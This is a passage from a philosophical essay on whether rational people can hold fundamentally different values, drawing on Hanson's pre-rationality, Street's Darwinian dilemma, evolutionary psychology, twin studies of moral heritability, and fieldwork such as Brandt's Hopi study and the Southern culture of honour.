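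Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues on Harsanyi's side. Some origins of a person's prior should worry her. If she learned that she strongly believed fleas sing because of an experiment on her brain, she would probably be irrational to keep believing it. Hanson thinks it might be just as irrational for her to be more optimistic than her sister because of random genetic differences.

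The standard models make this hard to express, because in them everybody always knows everybody's prior, which leaves no room for uncertainty about how the priors arose. So Hanson imagines an earlier version of each person who doesn't yet know which priors nature will hand out. This earlier self has a "pre-prior", which covers both ordinary events and the handing out of priors. He then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality. For person *i*, any event *E*, and the priors *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that nature gives to *n* people, it is:

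*q*ᵢ(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*)

Here *q*ᵢ is the person's pre-prior. In words, her actual prior must match what her earlier self would believe after learning who got which prior.

Suppose a gene gave Ruth her prior of 0.9, and she could as easily have inherited Omar's 0.1 while he got hers. She accepts that the genes had nothing to do with the contents of the urn. Her earlier self would then think a mostly red urn equally likely whichever gene she inherited. But the condition requires that probability to be 0.9 if she inherited her own gene and 0.1 if she inherited Omar's, which is impossible if the two must be equal. Ruth can keep her 0.9 only by believing that she was more likely to inherit it if the urn really was mostly red, and that Omar's gene carried no such information of its own.

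In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson sums this up as believing that "my prior had special origins", which few people could defend. His example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. The ordinary rules of inheritance treat them alike, and nobody thinks that a baby's genes depend on the size of the universe. If the astronomers agree about this, they can't both be pre-rational and keep different priors. Hanson allows that a prior may reflect the average attitude of one's species, but says this can't justify differences within the species.

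One of the main difficulties with Hanson's argument comes from Wei Dai's *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, which describes a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will give heads a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 on another toss. The robot can see that it violates Hanson's condition, but Hanson doesn't explain what it should do next. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later forum post, finds this troubling but agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position. Hanson replied that he was proposing one constraint on rationality, and that a complete method for becoming rational was too much to ask.

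The other difficulty is that some origins are worse than others. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suspected that he would have held many less rational beliefs if he had lived in the Dark Ages, but saw no reason to doubt his present beliefs because of that. Hanson conceded that someone who reasons this way can be reasonable without being pre-rational as he defined it. Hanson was mainly arguing against the idea that sane people can reasonably have different priors. So his argument works best where neither side can point to anything wrong with how the other's prior arose.

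### From priors to basic values

In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Wei Dai asked whether the same reasoning applies to values. The genetic lottery presumably influenced what people want as well as what they believe. If they should treat their priors as information about how nature made them, perhaps they should treat their goals the same way. But then everyone would have to end up with the same goals, or at least much less varied ones. Wei Dai thought this absurd, and a reason to doubt pre-rationality unless someone could explain why it applied only to priors.

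Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world, whereas values are about the person who holds them. A change in the person can therefore justify a change in values, but not a change in beliefs if the world stays the same. The person who thinks that fleas sing can look for singing fleas, and she has a reason to doubt herself once she hears about the experiment. In a case by Steve Omohundro that a commenter quotes, an arsonist alters an agent who loves books so that it enjoys burning them. This agent can learn everything the arsonist did without finding an error in its new desire, because wanting to burn books is not a claim about the world. It might still want its old love of books back, but only if it has kept some other value, such as loyalty to its former self, that counts against the change.

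The line between beliefs and values is not always clear. Suppose one farmer gives a flood a probability of 0.9 and counts the damage as 1, while another gives it 0.1 and counts the damage as 9. Both expect a loss of 0.9 and will pay the same for a wall, so nobody could tell them apart by this choice. Hanson accepts that probability and importance can trade off in this way, but he points out that people who say "unlikely" don't mean "unimportant". That distinction seems right for floods but is less clear for "strangers matter", which many people experience as something they have noticed about the world.

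Hanson's argument therefore applies to basic values only if they are attempts to get something right. If they are, Ruth needs a reason to think that her genes and parents gave her a better grasp of moral truth than Omar's gave him, and without one she should not simply keep her number. Otherwise, her values cannot be mistaken, so their random origin is not a defect. Hal Finney, whom Hanson quotes in *Far Future Disagreement*, makes this distinction between morality and goals. He thinks people arguably should not disagree about right and wrong, but that evolutionary competition makes it reasonable for everyone to have different goals.

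Even if values aim at truth, agreement might not bring people closer to it. A participant in the discussion of *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* notes that averaging many people's beliefs reduces random error but leaves any shared bias in place. Members of one species may well share a bias, since the same process of selection shaped them all.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) turns this worry into an argument against realism, the view that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

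Street first claims that natural selection has had a huge influence on what humans value. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to put their own children before strangers, and to repay those who help them. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Street thinks the influence was indirect. Selection worked on simple motivations, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and these later shaped the judgements people express in words. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own and soon mate with the mothers. Street argues that if humans had evolved more like lions, their considered moral views would probably have been very different.

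A realist has to say how selection relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, selection pushed human values towards whatever left more descendants, regardless of the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. The boat would arrive only by luck, and on this view most human value judgements are probably false. The realist may answer that people have had a long time to correct their values by reflection. Street replies that reflection tests some values against others, so if selection distorted them all, it also distorted the ones used for testing.

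If there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that early humans who could recognise moral truths survived better because of it. Street calls this the tracking account, and she thinks a simpler explanation, the adaptive link account, is better. People who feel that they should help those who have helped them will tend to do so, and this helped their ancestors survive whether or not the judgement was true. The feeling works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. Noticing a fire helps an animal because fire can injure it, but an independent moral truth can't injure anyone, so it is hard to see how noticing one would have helped. The adaptive link account also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than insiders, which the tracking account can't explain unless outsiders really do deserve worse.

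Street concludes that realism is false. She thinks people's reasons depend on their own values, and if so, it doesn't matter that many of those values came from natural selection.

Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks realists must explain why people's normative beliefs match independent truths, and he suggests a "pre-established harmony" in which the truths did not cause the judgements. Roughly, if survival is at least somewhat good, then selection, by favouring judgements that helped people survive, also favoured judgements that were approximately true. Critics object that Enoch relies on a value judgement when such judgements are themselves under suspicion. Creatures that evolved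 to survive would naturally find it hard to deny that survival is good.

That objection may be too demanding, since nobody can check their eyesight without using their eyes. Enoch's reply has another limit that matters more for Ruth and Omar, who both already think survival is good. If the reply works, it supports the values nearly all humans share, but it doesn't help them choose between a weight of 0.5 and one of 0.05.

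Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. He considers what follows if one normative claim, that pain is bad for whoever feels it, is true and what follows if it is false. If it is true, selection pushed people towards a truth by making them hate pain. If it is false, people are badly wrong about value, and a realist can admit it. But most realists would find that hard to admit, and the argument gives them no way of telling which case they are in.

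Pain is also realists' favorite example against Street. She replies that "pain" could mean either of two things. It could mean a sensation that the person feeling it need not dislike. In that case, a patient whose drugs make him enjoy the feeling of his broken leg has no reason to end the feeling itself, though he still has good reasons to let the leg heal. Or it could mean a sensation that the person dislikes, and then its badness depends on an attitude. Some realists accept this second answer, because they claim only that value is independent of what people believe about value, not that it is independent of raw likes and dislikes. On their view, all creatures that feel pain might share at least one reason, but it would be a reason to relieve their own pain, which Caligula does not deny having.

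### Whether to drop a value that evolved

Street's argument gives no reason to drop one evolved value rather than another. A realist who accepts that selection had nothing to do with the truth must suspect all evolved values equally, including those he would use to decide which to drop. On Street's own view, a value's evolved origin doesn't count against it.

Learning the origin of a value can still change someone's mind indirectly. Suppose a woman thinks she distrusts foreigners because they are dishonest. She then learns that people tend to distrust outsiders whatever the outsiders are like, because their ancestors did better by helping relatives and those likely to return a favour. She may check whether she has any evidence that foreigners are dishonest and find none. Her distrust should now go if it was a derived value, but if it was a first principle, the history alone won't remove it,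 and she will need another value, such as fairness, to give her a reason to reject it.

Two people can therefore learn the same history, understand the biology correctly, and disagree more than before. Suppose Ruth and Omar both come to believe that favouring compatriots grew out of the tendency to help relatives and likely partners. Ruth, who also cares about impartiality, decides that she has been giving in to an old instinct and raises the weight she gives foreigners' interests from 0.5 to 0.8. Omar, who cares about loyalty, is pleased to learn that it has such deep roots and keeps his weight at 0.05.

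Ruth might argue that impartiality is the more trustworthy value because natural selection doesn't explain it. But something else does, perhaps her teachers or the books she read. Street points out that the dilemma she poses doesn't essentially depend on Darwin, and that any large causal influence on people's values could raise the same problem. Ruth would have to show that her teachers were guided by moral truth in a way that natural selection was not.

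The evolutionary story also probably doesn't explain their quarrel. Street says that selection explains patterns across a population, such as the widespread tendency to care for one's children, but not why a particular person makes a particular judgement. She thinks most or all of the variation in people's full moral judgements probably comes from things like culture and upbringing. Selection may explain why both Ruth and Omar put compatriots first, but probably not why his weight is a tenth of hers.

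They would have the most reason to converge if both were realists and both thought that chance had decided who got which weight. Hanson's argument would then apply, because each would be treating a lucky draw as evidence if they kept their own weights. Suppose they both come to think 0.5 and 0.05 equally likely to be the correct weight, and act on the average, 0.275. If the aid would do 10 units of good abroad, each would value it at 2.75, against 1 at home, and both would vote for it. Philosophers disagree about whether people should average over moral views, so this agreement depends on a further principle that Omar could reject.

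Omar might also accept the new number and vote as he did before. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if people know independent truths about what they ought to do, this knowledge does not settle what to do. Omar could agree that 0.275 is his best estimate of how much foreigners matter and still care about them only a twentieth as much as he cares about his neighbours.

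## Can evolution leave one species with several sets of basic values?

Natural selection may explain why Ruth and Omar each put their own country first. Different first principles are harder to explain this way, because Ruth and Omar belong to one species and share most of their ancestors. A well-known argument from genetics suggests that members of a species inherit the same basic mental design and differ only in degree.

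### Why sexual reproduction keeps minds alike

Almost every human being is genetically unique, yet nearly everyone has the same organs in the same places. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, but they all do the same work. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that minds should follow the same pattern. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

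1. A complex adaptation is a part of the body or mind whose many components work together in a way that helped its owner's ancestors reproduce. It depends on many genes. A woman's reproductive system needs thousands.
2. Sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes, so it splits up combinations that worked well in the parents.
3. If the genes for a complex adaptation varied from person to person, hardly any child would get the full set.
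4. Selection can therefore build complex adaptations only from genes that nearly everyone carries.
5. The mind's adaptations are complex, since even recognising an object takes elaborate processing. So nearly everyone should have the same ones.

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers an adaptation that needs six genes. If 10% of people carry each gene, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) has all six. Someone who has one of the genes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having the other five, so selection hardly favours that gene. Yudkowsky thinks complex adaptations must evolve one gene at a time. One gene spreads because it is useful by itself, and a second gene that depends on it becomes useful only after the first has spread. He concludes that Einstein's brain had almost the same design as a village idiot's.

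A commenter on the essay objects that the later gene can spread even if only 20% of the population carries the earlier one, provided it doesn't harm people who lack the earlier one. Selection in its favour would be a fifth as strong, which might be enough. The objection holds for pairs of genes but doesn't help much with larger sets. If an adaptation needed ten genes and 20% of people carried each, only about one person in ten million would have them all.

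A species can still contain very different designs if every member carries the instructions for all of them. Men and women share nearly all their genes, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between two courses of development. In alligators, the switch is the temperature of the eggs. A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on what she eats as a larva.

Tooby and Cosmides allow for inherited differences, but mostly simple ones. A single gene lets some adults digest milk, and another protects against malaria. Everyone also carries some harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed. They think most other variation makes little difference to how people function and exists because parasites adapt to the most common proteins, which gives people with rare ones an advantage. They compare this to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites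 can eat only the wooden one, but people can live in all three in the same way. Such variation can have side effects on the mind. For example, everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, but it may be triggered more easily in some people.

### What the argument leaves open

If this is right, nobody inherits a whole system of motives that their neighbours lack. But people with the same motives can still disagree fundamentally by weighing them differently. Suppose Ruth gives foreigners' interests a weight of 0.5 and Omar gives them 0.05. They differ only in degree, but no amount of evidence is guaranteed to bring them to agree.

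Even if Omar's weight were zero, the underlying difference might be one of degree. Tooby and Cosmides point out that one person may develop a fear of snakes after an experience that leaves another unmoved, although both have the same mechanism for learning the fear and differ only in how much it takes to trigger it. Omar might likewise have the ordinary human capacity for sympathy with strangers, but with a threshold so high that nothing in his life will trigger it.

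The argument is also weaker for some values than for others. Tooby and Cosmides expect people to differ most where selection was weakest, and they note that people vary more in their taste in hats and their beliefs about gods than in their desire to keep breathing. Early humans couldn't help strangers on another continent, so selection can't have favoured giving those strangers' interests any particular weight. It had far more opportunity to make people hate pain and love their children.

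It is also unclear whether the argument covers first principles. According to the philosopher David Buller, evolutionary psychology holds that the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of specialised devices, each an adaptation for a particular problem. A mother's attachment to her baby might depend on such a device, but the belief that nobody should own land, which someone could hold as a first principle, probably doesn't.

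The argument also doesn't apply to every possible species, because it assumes that genes are separated as they pass down the generations, and some stay together. Tooby and Cosmides accept that small groups of neighbouring genes can stay together, but say nobody has observed even 20 interacting genes doing so in humans. In the ruff, a wading bird, males come in three inherited types that differ in plumage and in how they seek mates, and a long inverted stretch of chromosome keeps the relevant genes together. A rational species might similarly have inherited types that differ in their motives, though humans probably don't.

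### Disagreement as error about a shared standard

If human minds have nearly the same design, moral disagreements might be mistakes about something people share. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defends an account of this kind. Yudkowsky denied a reader's guess that he had written his essay on psychological unity to prepare to argue for an objective human morality, but such unity would make his account more plausible.

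In his example, Bob thinks abortion is wrong and Sally thinks it isn't. He says this is a disagreement only if they are talking about the same thing and can be wrong about it. He thinks each person's morality is something like a long calculation whose result that person can't look up. Bob may have miscalculated because he wrongly believes that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Or his Christian upbringing may still affect his judgement, though he has decided that it shouldn't. If Bob and Sally's calculations would give the same answer when done properly, at least one of them has made a mistake.

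If the calculations would give different answers, Yudkowsky doesn't call it a disagreement. He imagines one agent that wants only to make paperclips and another that wants only to make pencils. They act differently, but neither is wrong about anything, and they have nothing to argue about. Two people in this position would mistakenly think they disagreed. He considers it extreme to say that a fellow human's values differ from one's own in this way. He suggests that even a psychopath shares a standard with everyone else if he would, once fully informed, take a pill to cure himself.

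The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose objection prompted the post, replied that Bob and Sally could disagree even if one of them could not be moved by argument. In his view, morality involves standards that all fully reasonable agents share, and some humans will never be fully reasonable. If Ruth's and Omar's calculations really end in different weights, Yudkowsky would describe them as having different goals rather than disagreeing, but they would still vote opposite ways on the aid budget.

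Psychological unity doesn't settle whether people's calculations end in the same place. One commenter thought the argument for unity extended only so far, and asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man, "If you were fully informed, you would take a pill to change your orientation." Many gay people would refuse, and it is hard to see what error they would be making. The consistent Caligula would also refuse his pill. Sexual orientation shows that members of one species can have lasting differences in what they want, though it isn't a moral principle.

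People with the same design can also want incompatible things. Two mothers may love their children equally, for the same evolutionary reasons, and each may want the last place in a lifeboat for her own child. They might share the principle that any mother should try to save her own child first and still fight over the place.

### Hawks and doves

In his essay on psychological unity, Yudkowsky asks why two versions of a switch gene would both persist. If one produces a better design, it should spread until the other disappears. He makes an exception for the sexes, because neither can drive the other to extinction.

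Several commenters answered that other types can coexist too, if each does better when it is rare. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. Tooby and Cosmides describe a species of moth that can be brown or green. Birds learn to look for the more common colour, so moths of the rarer colour survive better and increase until the birds start looking for them instead.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price applied the same reasoning to fighting. Suppose pairs of animals meet over food that is worth 2 extra offspring, and a serious injury costs 4. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove threatens but retreats if the other animal attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. Two doves each get the food half the time, which averages 1. The average payoffs are:

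| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns on average −1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 − 3*p*, and a dove earns 1 − *p*. When half are hawks, both earn 0.5, so the proportions stay the same. If hawks rise to 60%, they earn 0.2 and doves earn 0.4, so the hawks decline. If hawks fall to 40%, they earn 0.8 and doves earn 0.6, so the hawks increase again. The mixture therefore persists, even though every animal would earn 1 if they were all doves. A single hawk in an all-dove population would earn 2, and its descendants would spread.

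But a population can have a mixture of strategies without a mixture of values. Hawks and doves both want the food, and neither wants to get hurt. The result is the same if every animal plays hawk in a random half of its encounters, so it doesn't even require two kinds of animal.

Hawks and doves would differ in their values if they wanted different things for their own sake. Hawks might love winning and fight over food they don't need, while doves might hate violence and refuse even a fight they were sure to win. If hawks also despised doves as cowards and doves condemned hawks as brutes, each side would have a foundational value. Selection could plausibly produce feelings like these, since an animal that loves fighting doesn't have to work out when fighting would benefit it. Even if the animals later learned to reason and discovered that both types do equally well, a hawk might still think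 a life without fighting was contemptible.

Nobody seems to have shown that human values work this way. Tooby and Cosmides would want evidence of three things: that a whole set of traits varies together, that the combination makes sense as a strategy, and that the strategy works less well as it becomes more common. In 1990, they knew of no personality trait that met all three conditions, although it is easy to imagine that impulsive people do better with cautious people around to rescue them, and that cautious people do better with impulsive people around. They also thought a strategy needing many coordinated changes would rarely depend on inherited differences, because sexual reproduction would break up the combination.

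### Other ways for differences to last

Changing conditions can slow the loss of variation. Suppose the number of bold birds is multiplied by 1.2 in years with plenty of food and by 0.8 in bad years, while the number of shy birds stays the same. After one good year and one bad one, the bold birds are at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of their original number, so they will slowly disappear if the years keep alternating. Differences between places preserve variety more reliably, since bold birds can do well in one valley and shy birds in the next.

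Mutation also keeps adding new differences. If a harmful variant arises once in every 100,000 copies of a gene, and its carriers have 1% fewer offspring, it settles at a frequency of about 0.00001 / 0.01, or one copy in a thousand. People have two copies of each gene, so if a thousand genes affect a trait, the average person carries about two such variants. These could leave some people with less sympathy than others, or with almost none. They are much less likely to give anyone an elaborate new set of motives, because random changes damage complex machinery far more often than they improve it.

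Development is the most promising route to larger differences. Tooby and Cosmides think a cue from the environment is usually a better switch than a gene, because it can match the individual to the circumstances. They contrast a child born into a Yanomamö village, who could expect violent conflict for most of his life, with one born into a 'Kung San band, who could expect relative peace. A child's family is a first sample of the social world, so harsh treatment at home may permanently lower the threshold for aggression. They suggest this is one reason abused children are more likely to become aggressive adults, though violent parents may also pass on genes that make violence more likely.

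If cues can set how readily people fight, they might also set how much people care about loyalty or about strangers. Then even identical twins raised apart could have different basic values. Sexual reproduction wouldn't prevent this, because everyone would inherit the capacity to develop either set. How far this happens in humans is uncertain.

### What twin studies find

Researchers have tried to measure the heritability of people's values, which is the share of the variation in those values that is associated with variation in genes. Heritability doesn't measure how far genes produce a trait. People have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is about zero because nearly everyone is born with two.

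Most estimates of heritability come from comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. The simplest method doubles the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, give figures from an earlier German study. For authoritarianism, a preference for security, convention and obedience, the correlations were 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.56. For social dominance, a preference for some groups ranking above others, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which gives only 0.08.

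These calculations are too simple, because people tend to marry those who share their politics. The twins' parents' scores correlated at 0.45 for authoritarianism and 0.42 for social dominance. If like-minded parents also have similar genes, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation, and the simple method underestimates the effect of genes.

Kandler and colleagues tried to correct for this in their own study by including parents and other siblings. They surveyed 5,089 people from 1,440 German families, with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They found that genes influenced authoritarianism and social dominance to a similar total extent. Parents also passed on authoritarianism by non-genetic means, and 17% of the variation in it came from children inheriting both their parents' genes and a home that those genes had helped to shape. After correction for measurement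 error, experiences that relatives didn't share accounted for 14% of the variation in authoritarianism and 37% in social dominance. The survey measured each attitude with only four questions, and people's answers to those four weren't very consistent.

A study by Timothy Bates comes closer to the dispute between Ruth and Omar. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, reports that Bates analysed answers from 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. He estimated a heritability of 58% for impartial beneficence, a commitment to promoting everyone's well-being without favourites, and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Growing up in the same home made little difference. Different genes seemed to influence the two traits, so a person could easily inherit a leaning towards one and not the other.

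This result counts against Street's suggestion that culture and upbringing explain most of the variation in people's full moral judgements. But all the twins lived in Australia, so the study couldn't detect the effect of a culture they all shared. Selection also may not have favoured the differences, since they could be side effects of variation that has nothing to do with morality.

Other results are less consistent. One theory holds that people have at least five basic kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty. In *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2022) estimated heritabilities of 49% and 66% for two broad groups of these concerns, using two twin samples totalling 2,020 people. But *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) notes that the only direct test published before it had found little evidence of genetic influence. Part of the difficulty is that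 a poor questionnaire can hide a real genetic effect by making identical twins look less alike than they are.

Critics also doubt the twin method itself. It usually assumes that the surroundings that affect a trait are no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal twins, but identical twins may well spend more time together or share more friends. Barnes, Wright and colleagues (2014) defended twin research against Burt and Simons, who had called it "fatally flawed". Estimates that use people's DNA directly are usually lower. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a post from a genetics newsletter, gives 45% for height where twin studies give 70% to 80%, and 6% for behavioural problems where twin studies give 58%. DNA studies can miss rare variants, so the true figures may lie in between. If the estimate for impartial beneficence fell as much as the one for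 behavioural problems, though, most of Bates's 58% would disappear.

Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show that people inherit different first principles. Tooby and Cosmides describe a rule everyone might share, such as "be aggressive when aggression works". Strong people following it would fight more than weak people, and since strength is partly heritable, aggressiveness would be too. Something similar may happen in politics. In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024), Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues found that political personality and trust in other people share some genetic influences. Trust is partly a belief about what others will do. If Omar inherited a suspicious temperament, he might oppose foreign aid because he expects officials to steal it, and an audit showing that they don't could change his mind.

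People can also give the same answer to a question for different reasons. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* (2022) distinguishes a principled concern with injustice from an opportunistic one and finds that both are heritable. Someone who complains of unfairness only when he is the victim may score about the same on a short questionnaire as someone who objects to it no matter who the victim is. To show that a disagreement is fundamental, researchers would have to find out which answers people would still give if their factual beliefs were corrected, and twin studies don't attempt this.

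### Darwin's hive bees

Evolution can more easily produce different basic values in different species than within one. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive bees. He thought unmarried women would then "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He still expected such creatures to have a conscience and to feel a sense of duty as humans do, but towards different acts.

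Separate species can have such different values because they don't interbreed. Their genes don't mix, so each can accumulate its own complex adaptations over millions of years. If Darwin was right, the bees' sense of duty counts against the idea that all intelligent social animals would evolve the same morality, but it is little evidence about whether the members of one species would agree with each other.

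The hive is a harder case than Darwin made it, because he describes sisters killing their brothers without considering the brothers' view. Male bees that could reason would probably not consider their own deaths a sacred duty, and the fertile daughters might object as well. Yet a queen and a worker can develop from the same egg, depending on how the workers feed the larva. So if bees became rational, one species might contain several groups with opposed first principles, without the inherited complex differences that Tooby and Cosmides rule out. The bees would need only one set of instructions that produced different motives in each sex and caste.

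Humans have no castes of this kind. Yudkowsky accepts that men and women could have evolved different emotions where selection pushed them in opposite directions. But selection on one sex usually affects the other too, which is why men have nipples.

### What culture can keep apart

The argument from sexual reproduction doesn't apply to what people learn. A child gets a random half of each parent's genes, but she can learn her mother's whole religion and none of her father's. A convert can take on a diet, a calendar, a marriage law and a view of the afterlife together, even if none of them makes much sense without the others. When a reader asked, Yudkowsky agreed that his principle doesn't hold for ideas, because people can make many coordinated changes at once.

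Culture can also preserve differences between groups that exchange members, whereas genetic differences tend to shrink. Suppose everyone in one village carries a certain gene variant and nobody in the next village does. If a tenth of each village moves to the other every generation, and everyone has the same number of children, the difference shrinks by a fifth each time. It falls from 100 percentage points to 80, then 64, and is about 11 after ten generations. Such mixing helps explain why about 85% of human genetic variation is within local groups rather than between them, according to figures Tooby and Cosmides cite.

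Now suppose the first village believes that the dead must be burned and the second believes that burning them is an outrage. Children in both villages adopt the view of most adults around them. A tenth of the adults in each village are newcomers, but their children learn the local view, so after ten generations every child still grows up with the original view of their village. Punishing dissent would make the difference even more stable. No gene for either view is necessary, and the children in both villages may learn in exactly the same way.

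In *Genes and Cultures*, Ehrlich and Feldman (2003) reject the claim that natural selection has programmed most human behaviour into the genome. They think this claim rests partly on the false idea that all humans once lived in the same environment. Tooby and Cosmides would answer that children can't learn anything without evolved mechanisms for learning. Both points can be true of the villages. Evolution may have given all the children a tendency to copy the people around them without determining what those people believe about the dead.

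Learned values are easier to lose than inherited ones. If an epidemic killed most of the adults in the village that cremates its dead, and families from the other village took in the orphans, the belief in cremation could disappear within a generation without any change in the orphans' genes.

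## How deep does human moral disagreement go?

The two villages are imaginary, but researchers have looked for real communities that differ as sharply over right and wrong. Humans are the only species they can study, since no other is known to argue about its principles. Researchers can easily find moral disagreements among humans, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular one is fundamental.

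### Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi

Anthropologists had described many customs that shocked their readers, but they often didn't record enough to show whether a custom came from different values or from different beliefs about, say, gods and the afterlife. So the American philosopher Richard Brandt went to live among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, and questioned them himself. He published the results as *Hopi Ethics* in 1954.

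One of Brandt's examples, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, concerns birds. Hopi children caught them, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long. An informant told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Many white Americans would have objected, and Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain the difference. The Hopi he interviewed believed neither that animals are unable to feel pain nor that birds are rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering. He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude towards the same facts.

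If he was right, the disagreement was fundamental, and probably about how much weight to give an animal's pain. The Hopi may have given a bird's pain some weight, but less than a child's amusement. Many white Americans of the time would have let a child hook a fish for fun, so the two groups may also have differed less than the example suggests.

Brandt asked his Hopi informants what they believed, but someone can believe that birds feel pain without ever picturing it. Philosophers who expect moral views to converge usually expect this only among people who are vividly aware of the facts. A Hopi father who imagined what a bird suffers when a child plays with it on a string might have stopped the game, and interviews about beliefs can't rule this out.

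The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams made a more sweeping objection in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She argued that what people do and say gets its meaning from their own culture, so an outsider can't be sure that he and his informants are judging the same thing. She thought this difficulty was "insuperable" for anyone who claims to have found an intractable disagreement between cultures. When Brandt saw a child tormenting an animal, for example, the Hopi may have seen something English has no good word for, in which case the two sides were not disagreeing about cruelty.

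This warning is useful, but a fieldworker can check for misunderstanding by asking each side to restate the other's view. Brandt's informants called his questions hard and were amazed at the suggestion that ethical questions might have no right answer, so they seem to have understood at least some of what he was asking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that if interviews can't establish disagreement between cultures, they can't establish agreement either. Moody-Adams could probably accept that. Feleppa (2000), in *Review of Fieldwork in Familiar Places*, describes her aim as defending moral objectivity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* cite her alongside philosophers who think objectivity doesn't require convergence. But anyone who wants to know whether human values differ would be left with no evidence either way.

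### The culture of honour

In 2008, the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that some moral disagreements can't be explained by one side having its facts wrong, reasoning badly or protecting its own interests. Fitzpatrick (2014) describes their two main cases in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*. One comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who compared white people in the American South and North. Both groups speak English and live under one government, so translation problems should be smaller than they were for Brandt.

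Nisbett and Cohen think the South has a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass shows that others can bully him. He must make the other man take it back, by violence if necessary. Such cultures tend to develop among herders, because thieves can easily drive off their animals and the police are far away. Many early settlers of the South came from herding regions of Britain. Herding has nearly disappeared from the South and police are now easy to find, but Nisbett and Cohen think the attitudes remain.

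They had several kinds of evidence:

- White southern men were much more likely than other white American men to be involved in killings that grew out of arguments, but not in killings during robberies or other serious crimes.
- In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts.
- Employers around the country received a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones were, but the two regions treated the thief alike.
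- At the University of Michigan, a researcher's accomplice bumped into male students in a corridor and swore at them. In the southerners, the stress hormone cortisol rose by more than three-quarters. In the northerners, it rose by about a third, which was no more than in students whom nobody had insulted.

Doris and Plakias thought that the usual explanations of moral disagreement, which are self-interest, factual disagreement and poor reasoning, did not fit the disagreement between northern and southern Americans. An Alabama employer who excuses a stranger from Michigan isn't making an exception for his own benefit. Northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult, and there is no sign that southerners reason worse.

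The two groups may still differ over a relevant fact. If the herding story is right, honour began with the belief that a man who ignores an insult will soon suffer something worse. If many southerners still believe this and most northerners don't, good evidence about what happens to men who walk away might reduce the disagreement. Other southerners might say that a man should never put up with an insult, even if doing so did him no harm. For them, honour would be a first principle. Nisbett and Cohen can't tell these two kinds of southerner apart with their methods.

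Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, objected that northerners and southerners may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence or how readily they forgive it. Their objection seems right about the letters, since an employer can write kindly to a killer and still think the killing was wrong. It is less convincing about the surveys, in which people said that violence was justified. A difference of degree can also be fundamental, as Ruth's and Omar's weights show.

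### Framing an innocent man

Doris and Plakias's other case uses unpublished data from Peng and colleagues, who gave Chinese and American students a story about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students, who were of European descent, tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

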